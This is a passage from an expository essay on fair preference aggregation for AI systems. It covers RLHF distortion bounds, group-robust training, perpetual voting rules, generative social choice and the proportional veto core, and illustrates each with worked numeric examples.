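A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with its own best lottery, and a distortion of 2 means it gets half as much.

Some distortion is unavoidable if developers learn only from comparisons, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. Suppose 17 percent of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 83 percent value A at 0 and B at only 0.1. At one plausible level of noise ($\beta=4$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\beta$ multiplies the difference in value), the minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority, whose preference is weak, chooses almost at random. A and B then each win half of the comparisons, even though A has an average value of 0.17 and B only 0.083. With a single comparison per person, a developer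 can't tell this population from one where the values of A and B are swapped.

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a population distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

when each person supplies one comparison. At $\beta=4$ this is 2.07. They also proved that Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit with enough data. This method looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats in more than half of all comparisons.

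Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list at once. With separate groups, a developer could simply run the Nash method on each of them. But a person can be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert, and can still receive only one lottery. Training separately for every combination of groups would split the data too finely, since ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations. Their algorithm works as follows:

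1. It keeps one lottery and one weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, it blends the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to, according to their weights.
3. The user compares two answers, one drawn from the blend and one picked at random from the rest.
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards answers that do well. If its lottery looks better than the blend, its weight goes up.
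5. The finished system averages the blends from all the rounds.

The number of comparisons needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size doubles the total needed. With enough data, every group's distortion falls to or below the limit given above. Distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite answer, provided the system is allowed to give that answer every time.

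The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They gave the algorithm one comparison from each person in the training data and measured the result on other people's ratings. A second test used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different characters. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-served group.

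| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The groupwise algorithm run without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With a distortion of 1.08, the worst-served group gets about 93 percent of the value of its best lottery, compared with 78 percent at 1.28. Both methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised the average value of the coffee across the population but left the worst-served group worse off than if people had received the four coffees at random. Random assignment was hard to beat partly because the experiment required every lottery, including the benchmarks, to stay fairly close to an equal mixture.

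A group can have a distortion as low as 1 and still reject every answer, if its members find even the best one intolerable. The system must also know which groups a user belongs to when it answers. Like the group audits in the previous section, it misses dissenters whom the list of groups doesn't single out.

Giving people different answers also changes what the developer has to certify. Each column of the acceptance table would represent a prompt instead of a fixed text, and each cell would record whether a person accepts the answer they would receive.

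### Can RLHF be good on average and bad for a minority?

Gölz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF does worse, with distortion that can grow exponentially with $\beta$. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gave before RLHF. The paper studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the fitted scores can be. When the compared answers come from the original model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, the best possible rate up to a constant factor. A mismatch increases the distortion, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper's subtitle therefore calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", where "utilitarian" means aiming for the highest average.

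This doesn't contradict the results about minorities, because the papers have different goals. Oko and colleagues ask how close one lottery comes to the highest possible average across the whole population. Chakraborty and colleagues ask how well the worst-served group can do, and Brodkey and colleagues ask how close each listed group comes to its own best lottery. In the example where 900 people accept only A and 100 accept only B, each goal has a different solution.

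| Goal | Acceptance among the 900 | Acceptance among the 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average with one lottery | 100 percent | 0 | 90 percent |
| Highest minimum with one lottery | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Each group's own best lottery | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

If an accepted answer is worth 1 and a rejected one 0, the first row has a population distortion of exactly 1. This means no single lottery could do better on average, even though the minority gets no answers it accepts. The fixed-bloc case may be this kind of success by the utilitarian standard. The last row looks best, but it requires a developer to know who belongs to which group and be willing to give the groups different answers.

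### Finding groups from people's choices

If nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can try to infer them. Chakraborty and colleagues start with two or more reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts their choices. They then refit each model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the method had put every user in the right group after four rounds. Real people's preferences are unlikely to divide so neatly, and the developer has to decide how many groups to look for.

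Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to 1,300 emotional support conversations. The people seeking help had rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars during the conversation. Fu and colleagues first placed a conversation in the minority if at most 60 percent of its ratings were above three stars, which was true of 18.6 percent of conversations. In these conversations, 44 percent of emotional responses, such as reassurance, got four or five stars, compared with 33 percent of practical ones, such as suggestions. In the rest, the figures were 94 and 91 percent. The kind of response could therefore matter more for the people who were hardest to satisfy.

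The clustering algorithm trained two language models and assigned each user to the one that better predicted the user's conversations. It didn't use the 60 percent rule. It was meant to predict satisfaction rather than write better responses, but a developer could use such predictions in training. The 18.6 percent isn't an estimate of how many people are persistent dissenters, because each conversation contains only a handful of ratings and a person who gives four stars half of the time would count as part of the minority.

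### When dissatisfied users leave

A further difficulty arises when developers retrain a system on data from its current users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how a minority can shrink as a result. People who get bad results are more likely to leave, so the next version learns from fewer of them and serves those who remain even worse. In their model, the number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

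$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its members who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of new members who join.

Small accidents can start this process. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size that a classifier initially served equally well. One group happened to make up slightly less of the data, so the next classifier slightly favoured the other, and the gap widened. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group was left. They also found that an equal split is unstable if improving the results for one group harms the other enough and people's decisions to stay are sensitive to the results.

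Departures also make the system look better, even if its outputs haven't changed. In the mixed case, if the 100 people who reject 82 percent of outputs leave, overall acceptance rises from 90 percent to 98 percent, the rate among the remaining 900. In the fixed-bloc case, it would rise to 100 percent.

New users don't prevent this. Suppose 100 people join the small group and 900 join the large one every month, and each group loses a share of its members equal to its rejection rate. The small group settles at 100/0.82, or about 122 users, and the large one at 900/0.02, or 45,000. The small group still makes up a tenth of new users, but only 0.3 percent of current users. A random survey of current users would then show 97.8 percent acceptance.

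### Protecting groups without knowing them

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimization, in which the developer considers all populations within a set distance of the observed one and trains for the one with the worst result. If the distance is large enough, one of these populations consists entirely of the minority, so the training protects the minority even though nobody has identified its members. The researchers relate this aim to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off group.

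They measure distance with the chi-square divergence. If person $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the observed population and $q_i$ of the altered one, it is

$$D=\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)^2$$

In practice, the developer sets a cutoff, ignores every loss below it, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. Training minimizes the average of these squares. Squaring makes very large losses count for more than slightly large ones. The developer can try different cutoffs to find the best one.

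In the simulation with two groups, accuracy for the minority fell after about 300 rounds of ordinary training in most runs, but stayed at about 80 percent with robust training. Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Each participant copied ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of ten systems, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over time. Robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

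The evidence about users leaving is indirect, because participants only said what they intended to do and the researchers assigned the dialects. The training losses were also an imperfect guide to satisfaction. Users of African-American English were more satisfied than the others, apparently because they valued correct completions of slang more than completions of common words.

A more serious objection is that robust training gives the most weight to whoever has the highest losses, whatever the reason. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker can create data that resemble a badly served minority. Ordinary robust statistics reduces the influence of such outliers, but doing that here could remove the people the method is meant to protect, as the filters for careless raters could.

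### Should the worst tenth be ratings or people?

Robust training can protect persistent dissenters only if the developer applies it to people instead of individual ratings. Each of the three running examples has 100,000 ratings, of which 10,000 are rejections. If a rejection counts as a loss of 1 and an acceptance as 0, the worst tenth of the ratings is made up of all the rejections, so its tail mean is 1 in all three cases. The tail means for the worst tenth of people, given in the previous section, differ between the cases.

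| Tail mean of the worst tenth | Fixed bloc | Mixed | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the ratings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Of the people | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

*Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that uses the second row, for systems that learn from data on people's phones without collecting it centrally. In each round, a sample of phones measures how badly the current model does for their owners. The server estimates the error cutoff for the worst-served share of owners, such as a tenth, and updates the model using only the phones above it. Random noise in the calculation protects the owners' privacy. In experiments with images and text, the method reduced the highest error rates across people while keeping the average error competitive with standard methods.

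Pillutla and colleagues show that minimizing the mean loss of the worst-served tenth is also a form of distributionally robust optimization. It is the same as training for the worst population in which nobody counts for more than ten times their normal weight. Among 1,000 people, each can have at most a hundredth of the total weight, so the worst such population consists of the 100 people with the highest losses.

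The chi-square version leads to the same conclusion about ratings and people. To turn the observed population into one that contains only a particular tenth, the developer multiplies the weight of everyone in that tenth by ten and reduces everyone else's to zero. The chi-square distance is then

$$0.1\times(10-1)^2+0.9\times(0-1)^2=9$$

Within a distance of 9, the worst average loss is $\sqrt{9} = 3$ standard deviations above the original average. This holds as long as no weights have to be negative, and none do in any of these cases.

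| | Average loss | Standard deviation | Worst average within distance 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all three cases | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| People, fixed bloc | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| People, mixed | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| People, rotating | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The chi-square results match the tail means exactly here, but they can be higher because the chi-square set contains other populations as well as every group that makes up a tenth of people. In an earlier example, 6.6 percent of people rejected everything and the rest rejected 3.6 percent of outputs. The tail mean of the worst tenth there is 0.67, while the chi-square calculation gives 0.82.

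Hashimoto and colleagues use a more cautious distance. Their general bound for a group with a share $\alpha$ of the population is $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81 for a tenth. A distance of 9 is enough to cover any tenth, since no person's weight has to rise more than tenfold. A distance of 81 also covers groups as small as 1.2 percent. The worst average in the mixed case is still 0.82, because nobody's loss is higher than that. In other populations, however, the larger distance could make training concentrate on about 12 people in every thousand.

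Robust training has no useful effect when its unit is the yes-or-no rating, because the standard deviation, and therefore the worst average, then depends only on the overall rejection rate. A system with 5 percent rejections gets a worst average of 0.70, whether the rejections come from one bloc or from everybody in turn. The only way to lower the worst average is to lower the overall rejection rate, which ordinary training already does. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose for losses of this kind, because the worst population may consist entirely of errors.

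Recent work on language models mostly leaves this problem open. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) trains models to cope with shifts in preferences, using chi-square and two other distance measures. The method outperformed earlier ones when the mixture of preferences changed after training. But each data point is a prompt with a pair of answers, and nothing links comparisons made by the same person. Ten comparisons that the model fits badly have the same effect whether they came from one person or ten. Because the losses aren't simply 0 or 1, the robust weighting does change the training, but it doesn't specifically help someone whom the system fails every time.

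Training on each person's average rating requires several ratings per person. With too few, some ordinary users look like dissenters, which is also a problem in testing.

### The price in overall acceptance

Suppose a developer starts from the mixed case and retrains the system for the people it serves worst. Acceptance among the 100 dissenters rises from 18 to 70 percent, and acceptance among the other 900 people falls from 98 to 88 percent. The overall rate is now

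$$0.9\times0.88+0.1\times0.70=0.862$$

Acceptance among the dissenters has risen by 52 percentage points, but overall acceptance has fallen to 86.2 percent, below the 90 percent guarantee. A typical output has gained 52 accepters among the dissenters and lost 90 among the majority. Because the majority is nine times as large, each percentage point it loses cancels nine points gained by the dissenters. To raise acceptance among the dissenters to 70 percent and still meet the guarantee, the developer would have to keep acceptance among the majority at 92.2 percent or higher.

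A developer could build this limit into the training by maximizing worst-group acceptance among systems that reach 90 percent on every output. This would rule out the retrained system but allow one with 93 percent acceptance in the majority and 70 percent among the dissenters, if such a system exists. Brodkey and colleagues mention a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that does the reverse, setting a minimum for protected groups and then maximizing the average for everyone. That method would choose the retrained system over the original if the minimum were 70 percent acceptance and no other system that met it had a higher average.

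If those two systems are the only options, the guarantee requires choosing the original, in which 100 people reject 82 outputs each. In the retrained system, the same people reject 30 each and the others reject 12. This leaves no persistent dissenters but raises total rejections from 10,000 to 13,800.

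## Could the minority get its way on a fair share of outputs?

A developer could also have people take turns getting an answer they accept. Suppose again that 900 people accept only answer A and 100 accept only answer B. Max-min training would give each answer half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. The system could instead give A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, matching each group's share of the population. Voting theorists have worked out how to take turns, whether or not fairness requires it.

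### Extra weight for people who lost

Perpetual voting, which the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, is a family of rules for groups that make many decisions one after another. In each round, everyone approves one or more options, and the rule picks one for the group based partly on who won earlier rounds, without information about later decisions. Ordinary approval voting picks the option with the most approvals regardless of earlier results, so a fixed bloc of 51 percent wins every time.

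Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, compare several of these rules. One of them, Perpetual PAV (short for proportional approval voting), gives a weight of $1/(s+1)$ to a person who has approved the winning option in $s$ earlier rounds. The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. With 900 supporters of A and 100 of B, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | Weight behind A | Weight behind B | Winner |
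|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | A |
| 2 | 450 | 100 | A |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | A |
| 4 | 225 | 100 | A |
| 5 | 180 | 100 | A |
| 6 | 150 | 100 | A |
| 7 | 129 | 100 | A |
| 8 | 112.5 | 100 | A |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | A (tie) |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | B |

If the tie in round 9 had gone to B, A would have won round 10, so B wins one round in ten either way. Perpetual PAV therefore satisfies simple proportionality. This property requires that if each voter wants the same single option in every round, each option wins rounds in proportion to its support, over as many rounds as there are voters.

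A second property is bounded dry spells. A dry spell is a run of rounds in which a person approves none of the winners, and a rule bounds dry spells if their length can't exceed a limit that depends only on the number of voters. Perpetual PAV lacks this property, which would matter for a chatbot because many of its outputs are uncontroversial. Suppose everyone accepts the first 90 outputs before the dispute between A and B starts. Everyone's weight has fallen to 1/91, and further wins reduce the majority's weight very slowly, so the minority loses the next 728 rounds before the two sides' total weights are equal.

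Another rule, Perpetual Consensus, avoids this problem. Everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round, while the winners lose a total weight equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. When everyone wins, each person loses 1 and gains 1, so the 90 easy outputs leave the weights unchanged. B wins the fifth or sixth disputed round, depending on how the rule breaks a tie, and every tenth one after that.

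Keeping everyone's wait for an output they accept short isn't enough to make a rule fair. If people take turns deciding for everyone, nobody waits longer than it takes for each person to have a turn, and no rule can guarantee a shorter wait. Lackner and Maly still call this rule unacceptable, because each decision takes only one person's wishes into account.

### How much is a group entitled to?

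Simple proportionality applies only when people's preferences never change and each person approves a single option. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study the general case. They aim for a group with a given share of the voters to control that share of the rounds. A group agrees in a round if there is at least one option that all its members approve. If a group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters agrees in $k$ rounds, it is entitled to

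$$\lfloor \alpha k \rfloor$$

successful rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the fixed-bloc case, the bloc has a share of 0.1. If there is an alternative to each of the 100 outputs that the whole bloc would accept, it is entitled to ten successes.

The axioms differ in how they count a group's successes. Proportional justified representation (PJR) counts every round in which at least one member of the group approves the winner, even if it is a different member each time. A group of two that is owed four rounds could therefore satisfy PJR with each member approving the winner in only two. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member to approve the winner in as many rounds as the group is owed.

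Both axioms protect only people who agree on what they want. If the 100 dissenters reject the outputs for unrelated reasons and no alternative would suit any two of them, each counts as a group of one among 1,000 people. Over 100 rounds, such a group is entitled to 0.1 successes, which rounds down to none.

The axioms also guarantee little to small groups. In the mixed case, members of the small group accept 18 of the 100 outputs and reject the other 82. Since 18 is more than the ten they could claim, the axioms require nothing more. Likewise, a bloc that accepts ten answers about spreadsheets could lose every dispute about religion, and the axioms would still be satisfied.

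Chandak and colleagues proved that Perpetual Phragmén, a rule based on a nineteenth-century method for electing the Swedish parliament, satisfies PJR. Each time an option wins, the rule divides one point among that option's supporters. It picks the option that keeps the highest individual point total as low as possible. The rule decides round by round, as a chatbot would have to. A rule can satisfy EJR if it knows everyone's preferences for all the rounds in advance, but not otherwise.

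They also tested the rules on the Moral Machine, a dataset of people's choices about whom a self-driving car should endanger. They trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 new dilemmas, picked for high disagreement. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as approval voting in 84 percent of the dilemmas. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries, so equal representation in the training data didn't give the countries balanced influence over the decisions.

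### Missing and insincere judgements

These rules require everyone's approvals in every round, but users of an AI system rarely rate its outputs. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters, with a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, over 50 rounds. When some voters were absent, dry spells grew longer under the perpetual rules. Influence became more equal under Perpetual Phragmén but less equal under Perpetual Consensus, where absent voters gain weight every round without losing any for wins, so they return with too much influence.

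Shah and colleagues then gave each absent voter an artificial delegate, a model that predicts the voter's approvals from earlier ones. This restored most measures of fairness to about the level of full turnout, as long as voters missed no more than half of the rounds. Smaller minorities still tended to have longer dry spells. Real people would be harder to predict than these voters, whose preferences were generated by a formula with almost the same form as the delegates' model.

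People may also misreport their views when past losses give them extra influence. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, discuss free-riding, in which a voter withholds approval from an option that will win anyway, to look neglected and gain influence later. They prove that under Perpetual Phragmén nobody can gain in the current round by misreporting, but a voter may still gain in later rounds. In an AI system, free-riding would also distort the acceptance data, because users would reject outputs they could tolerate.

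### When nobody has to lose often

Even with a proportional share, a tenth of the population may lose nine disputes in ten. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, ask whether a rule can keep everyone's losses low. No rule can do so if two people eat together every week and one accepts only pizza while the other accepts only curry, because one of them must lose at least half the time. A rule can do so if the same people rarely conflict with each other.

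With two options per round, two people conflict when neither option suits both. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that if no pair conflicts more than $C$ times in $T$ rounds, some rule keeps each person's losses to roughly $\sqrt{CT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $C$ stays fixed, the share of rounds each person loses shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The proof doesn't provide a practical rule, but they also give an explicit one with a somewhat weaker bound. It multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor after each loss, then picks the option that adds least to the total weight.

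Approval voting has no such guarantee, even when each pair of people conflicts at most once. Suppose 201 people face 100 choices between A and B. One person rejects A every time, while two others reject B, a different two in each round. Approval voting always picks A because fewer people reject it, so one person loses all 100 rounds. Alternating between A and B would halve that person's losses, and 100 others would each get one output they reject. Every output would still have at least 99 percent acceptance.

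A developer can keep the 90 percent floor and still let groups take turns getting their way, by discarding every option that fewer than 90 percent of people accept and applying a perpetual rule to the rest. This helps dissenters only if they accept at least one of the remaining options.

### Why 90 percent acceptance can rule out taking turns

When tastes are strictly opposed, no such option remains. If 900 people accept only A and 100 accept only B, then B has 10 percent acceptance, far below the floor. Suppose the developer gives B one time in ten anyway. Nine tenths of the outputs have 90 percent acceptance and the last tenth has 10 percent, so overall acceptance is

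$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

The per-output and pooled guarantees both fail. Each time the system gives B instead of A, it gains 100 acceptances and loses 900.

| Outputs out of 100 that suit the minority | Rejected by each majority member | Rejected by each minority member | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 89.2 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 82 percent |
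| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 percent |

The 90/90 claim from the first section does allow a proportional share. If ten of 100 outputs go to the minority, the other 90 still have 90 percent acceptance, and the claim doesn't restrict those ten. A developer who wants to allow turn-taking could therefore make this weaker claim and give the minority the ten exceptions. But a proportional share wouldn't end persistent dissent, because the minority would still reject 90 of the 100 outputs. To bring that down to 50, the developer would have to give the minority half of the outputs, as max-min training does.

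*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) measures this loss in general. The price of an axiom is the worst-case ratio of the largest possible total of approvals to the largest total that satisfies the axiom. In the example above, the ratio with a proportional share is 90/82, or about 1.10. The weakest axiom, justified representation, requires only that a large enough group that agrees often enough succeed at least once. Its price falls towards 1, meaning no loss, when there are many more rounds than people. For PJR and EJR, the price can still grow with the square root of the number of people when there are about as many rounds as people. The per-output guarantee rules out even a single output for the minority, since only 10 percent of people would accept it.

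Real disagreements are often less extreme. Chandak and colleagues applied their rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado, treating each office or ballot measure as a round. A version of PAV that is given all the ballots in advance spread satisfaction more evenly than the usual method of picking the most popular option, and barely lowered the average. Presumably few of these voters disagreed with the majority on every issue.

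### Publishing several statements

The conflict also depends on choosing one option for everybody in each round. If the task is to summarize what people think, a developer can publish several statements instead. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write a set of statements, or slate, and to predict how well each one represents each person. To represent 100 people with five statements, their method works as follows:

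1. Find a statement and 20 people such that the lowest rating among those 20 is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate, and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has five statements.

If the model's predictions and statements are as good as possible, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This axiom matches each statement to an equal share of the people, here 20. The result violates it if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their own statement below that level. The method prevents this because when it sets aside the first of those people, the other statement is still available for all of them, so the statement it picks must have at least as high a minimum rating.

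Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They used GPT-4o and written answers from 100 US residents to produce five statements, then asked another 100 residents to rate them. Three statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement in the way that maximized the average rating. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

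Much of this success came from having several statements. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, 78 participants gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. On a scale from 0 to 6, the matched statements on the main slate had an average rating of 5.31, while the average over all ten statements, without matching, was 2.74.

Each statement in a slate of five represents a fifth of the population, so the fixed bloc, at a tenth, isn't guaranteed one. It would need a slate of ten. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a smaller group can have a shorter statement. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading. In that case, their axiom gives the majority nine tenths of the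 space, which leaves the minority 16 words in a slate of 160.

They also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the language model makes larger errors. On three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for improving a city, their system got higher average ratings and showed fewer signs of unfair representation than all four alternatives they tried. But the ratings came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the reviews and suggestions.

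A person may reject a slate even if one of its statements represents their view. Someone who finds an opposing view intolerable may reject any slate that includes it. One person flagged even the balanced answer about beef in the first section.

### Giving people different answers

A chatbot can go further and give each person only the answer that suits them. If 900 people get A and 100 get B, everyone accepts the answer they get and nobody has to take turns.

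The system has to work out which version each person would accept. If it classifies 95 percent of each group correctly, overall acceptance is 95 percent. But if it never revises its classifications, 45 people in the majority and five in the minority will get the wrong version every time and become the new persistent dissenters. With 85 percent accuracy, the minority's average rejection rate still falls from 100 to 15 percent, but overall acceptance is only 85 percent, below the 90 percent mark.

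In the abortion survey, GPT-4o used participants' written answers and their ratings of four statements to predict how they would rate another. Its average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. A chatbot often has much less information about a new user.

Personal versions can also harm people who never see them. Suppose a landlord asks for help choosing tenants and accepts advice to turn away families with children. An acceptance table with a row for the landlord but none for the applicants would count this as a success. The guarantee is supposed to cover the people a system affects, so the applicants need rows too. The advice is then a shared output again, and there may be no version that the landlord and the applicants all accept. Some people also object to what others receive. A person who believes that eating meat is murder may reject a system that gives anyone recipes for beef,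 even if it carefully tailors the answers it gives that person.

### Outputs that everyone has to share

Some outputs, such as a public summary of a consultation or a policy on what a chatbot may discuss with children, can't have personal versions. The majority and minority can still take turns deciding these, but if every turn counts equally, a dispute over a font counts as much as a dispute over abortion. A minority could then get its entire proportional share on matters it barely cares about.

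Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting the issues by importance, but a single set of weights won't suit a minority whose priorities differ from everyone else's. Lackner and Maly mention an alternative, storable votes, which lets people save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. This lets a minority concentrate its influence, but people have to guess which disputes will come up later, and those who plan badly may get less than their share.

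*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper, applies proportional fairness within a single text. It treats the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate collective decision. But people accept or reject the text as a whole. If nine paragraphs argue for A and the tenth argues for B, supporters of A and supporters of B may both find the text intolerable.

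## Can a single output be made acceptable to the minority too?

When everyone has to share one output, the developer can still choose which one. A language model can write hundreds of answers to the same prompt, and some may suit the minority much better while suiting the majority almost as well. Overall acceptance is a poor way to identify those answers. Suppose the two groups in the mixed case, one of 900 people and one of 100, judge three of the answers.

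| Candidate | Acceptance among the 900 | Acceptance among the 100 | Overall | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98 percent | 18 percent | 90.0 percent | 0.18 |
| Y | 93 percent | 65 percent | 90.2 percent | 0.60 |
| Z | 70 percent | 70 percent | 70.0 percent | 0.49 |

X is a typical output from the mixed case. Y has almost the same overall acceptance, but 47 more people in the small group accept it.

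### Multiplying acceptance across groups

Group-aware consensus is the product in the last column. For a statement or output $s$ and a set of groups $G$, it is

$$\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{accept } s\mid g)$$

X scores 0.98 × 0.18, or about 0.18. If 90 percent of each group accepted the output, there would still be 900 acceptances, but the score would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A product of rates can't exceed the lowest of them, so an output that one group rejects almost unanimously has a low score, however small the group is.

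The measure comes from Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues used it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. About 1,000 US adults proposed principles and voted on them. The 275 statements left after moderation had a median score of 0.70 and a minimum of 0.04. The researchers kept those that scored at least 0.723, so at least 72.3 percent of each group agreed with each one. They set the cutoff there to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic was already using.

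The meaning of a threshold like 0.723 depends on the number of groups. If 90 percent of every group accept an output, it scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.66 with four.

Who is in each group matters even more. Polis places participants on a map according to their votes, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups. Huang and colleagues ended up with two groups, which may be too few to separate a small bloc from everyone else. Suppose the algorithm groups the 100 people in the fixed bloc with 300 people who accept everything. Acceptance is 75 percent in that group and 100 percent in the other, so every output scores 0.75 and passes. If the bloc had its own group, every output would score zero.

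Agreeing with a principle is also easier than accepting what follows from it. Two people can vote for an unbiased chatbot and still disagree about whether its answer on immigration is biased.

### A veto in proportion to size

The proportional veto core protects groups without anyone having to list them. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced it in 1981 for elections with a fixed set of candidates. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text written by AI, where the possible alternatives are unlimited.

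In their model, everyone ranks the alternatives, and the developer specifies a pool to draw them from, such as the answers a particular language model gives to a prompt. Let $T$ be a coalition of people out of a population of $n$. The coalition blocks an output if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives $S$ to it, and that set makes up a large enough share $\mu(S)$ of the pool:

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon$$

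The number $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which we can set to zero for now. The core is the set of outputs that no coalition blocks.

Suppose a population of 1,000 people and a pool of 100 equally likely answers. A coalition of 100 people is a tenth of the population, so it blocks an output if there are more than 90 percent of the answers, or at least 91, that every member prefers to it. The coalition can therefore block only an output that every member ranks among the nine worst answers. A coalition of 300 people needs only 71 answers that all its members prefer, and a coalition of 900 needs 11.

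Under the core, a cohesive bloc that ranks an output at the very bottom can block it, but people who dislike it for unrelated reasons and share few preferences can't. An acceptance count doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

The core uses rankings, so it does not directly promise anyone an answer they accept, but it does so indirectly if the pool contains enough answers that everyone in a bloc accepts. People prefer every answer they accept to every answer they reject, so if all 100 members of a bloc accept the same 91 of 100 answers, they can block any answer that they all reject. If they accept only ten, they can block at most nine of the 90 they reject.

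How much the veto helps a minority therefore depends on the pool. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Even a minority of 2 percent of the population could block the insults, because it prefers 99 percent of the pool to them, and a group that size needs to prefer only a little more than 98 percent. If half of the model's answers were insults, the insulted group could block them only if it made up more than half of the population.

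Chooi and colleagues suggest several pools, including the output of a model chosen for its neutrality. Another option, which they use in their experiments, is to pick people at random and have a language model write an answer from each person's point of view. With 900 supporters of A and 100 supporters of B, about 90 percent of the answers in that pool would favor A. The minority would then be the bloc that accepts only ten answers in 100.

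### Finding an output that no coalition blocks

An output's critical epsilon measures how far it is from the core. It is calculated from each coalition's share of the population plus the share of the pool that all its members prefer to the output, minus 1. If a tenth of people all prefer the same 98 percent of the pool to the output, the result is 0.08. The critical epsilon is the highest result for any coalition, or zero if none is positive. It is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition blocks the output, so lower is better.

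Small groups lose the most from tolerance. A tenth of the population can't push the figure above 0.1, even if its members prefer everything else in the pool, so a tolerance of 0.1 leaves them with no veto.

Chooi and colleagues find an output with a simple procedure:

1. Draw a large number of alternatives from the pool.
2. Pick a person at random, ask for their least favourite among the remaining alternatives, and delete it.
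3. Repeat the second step until only one alternative is left.

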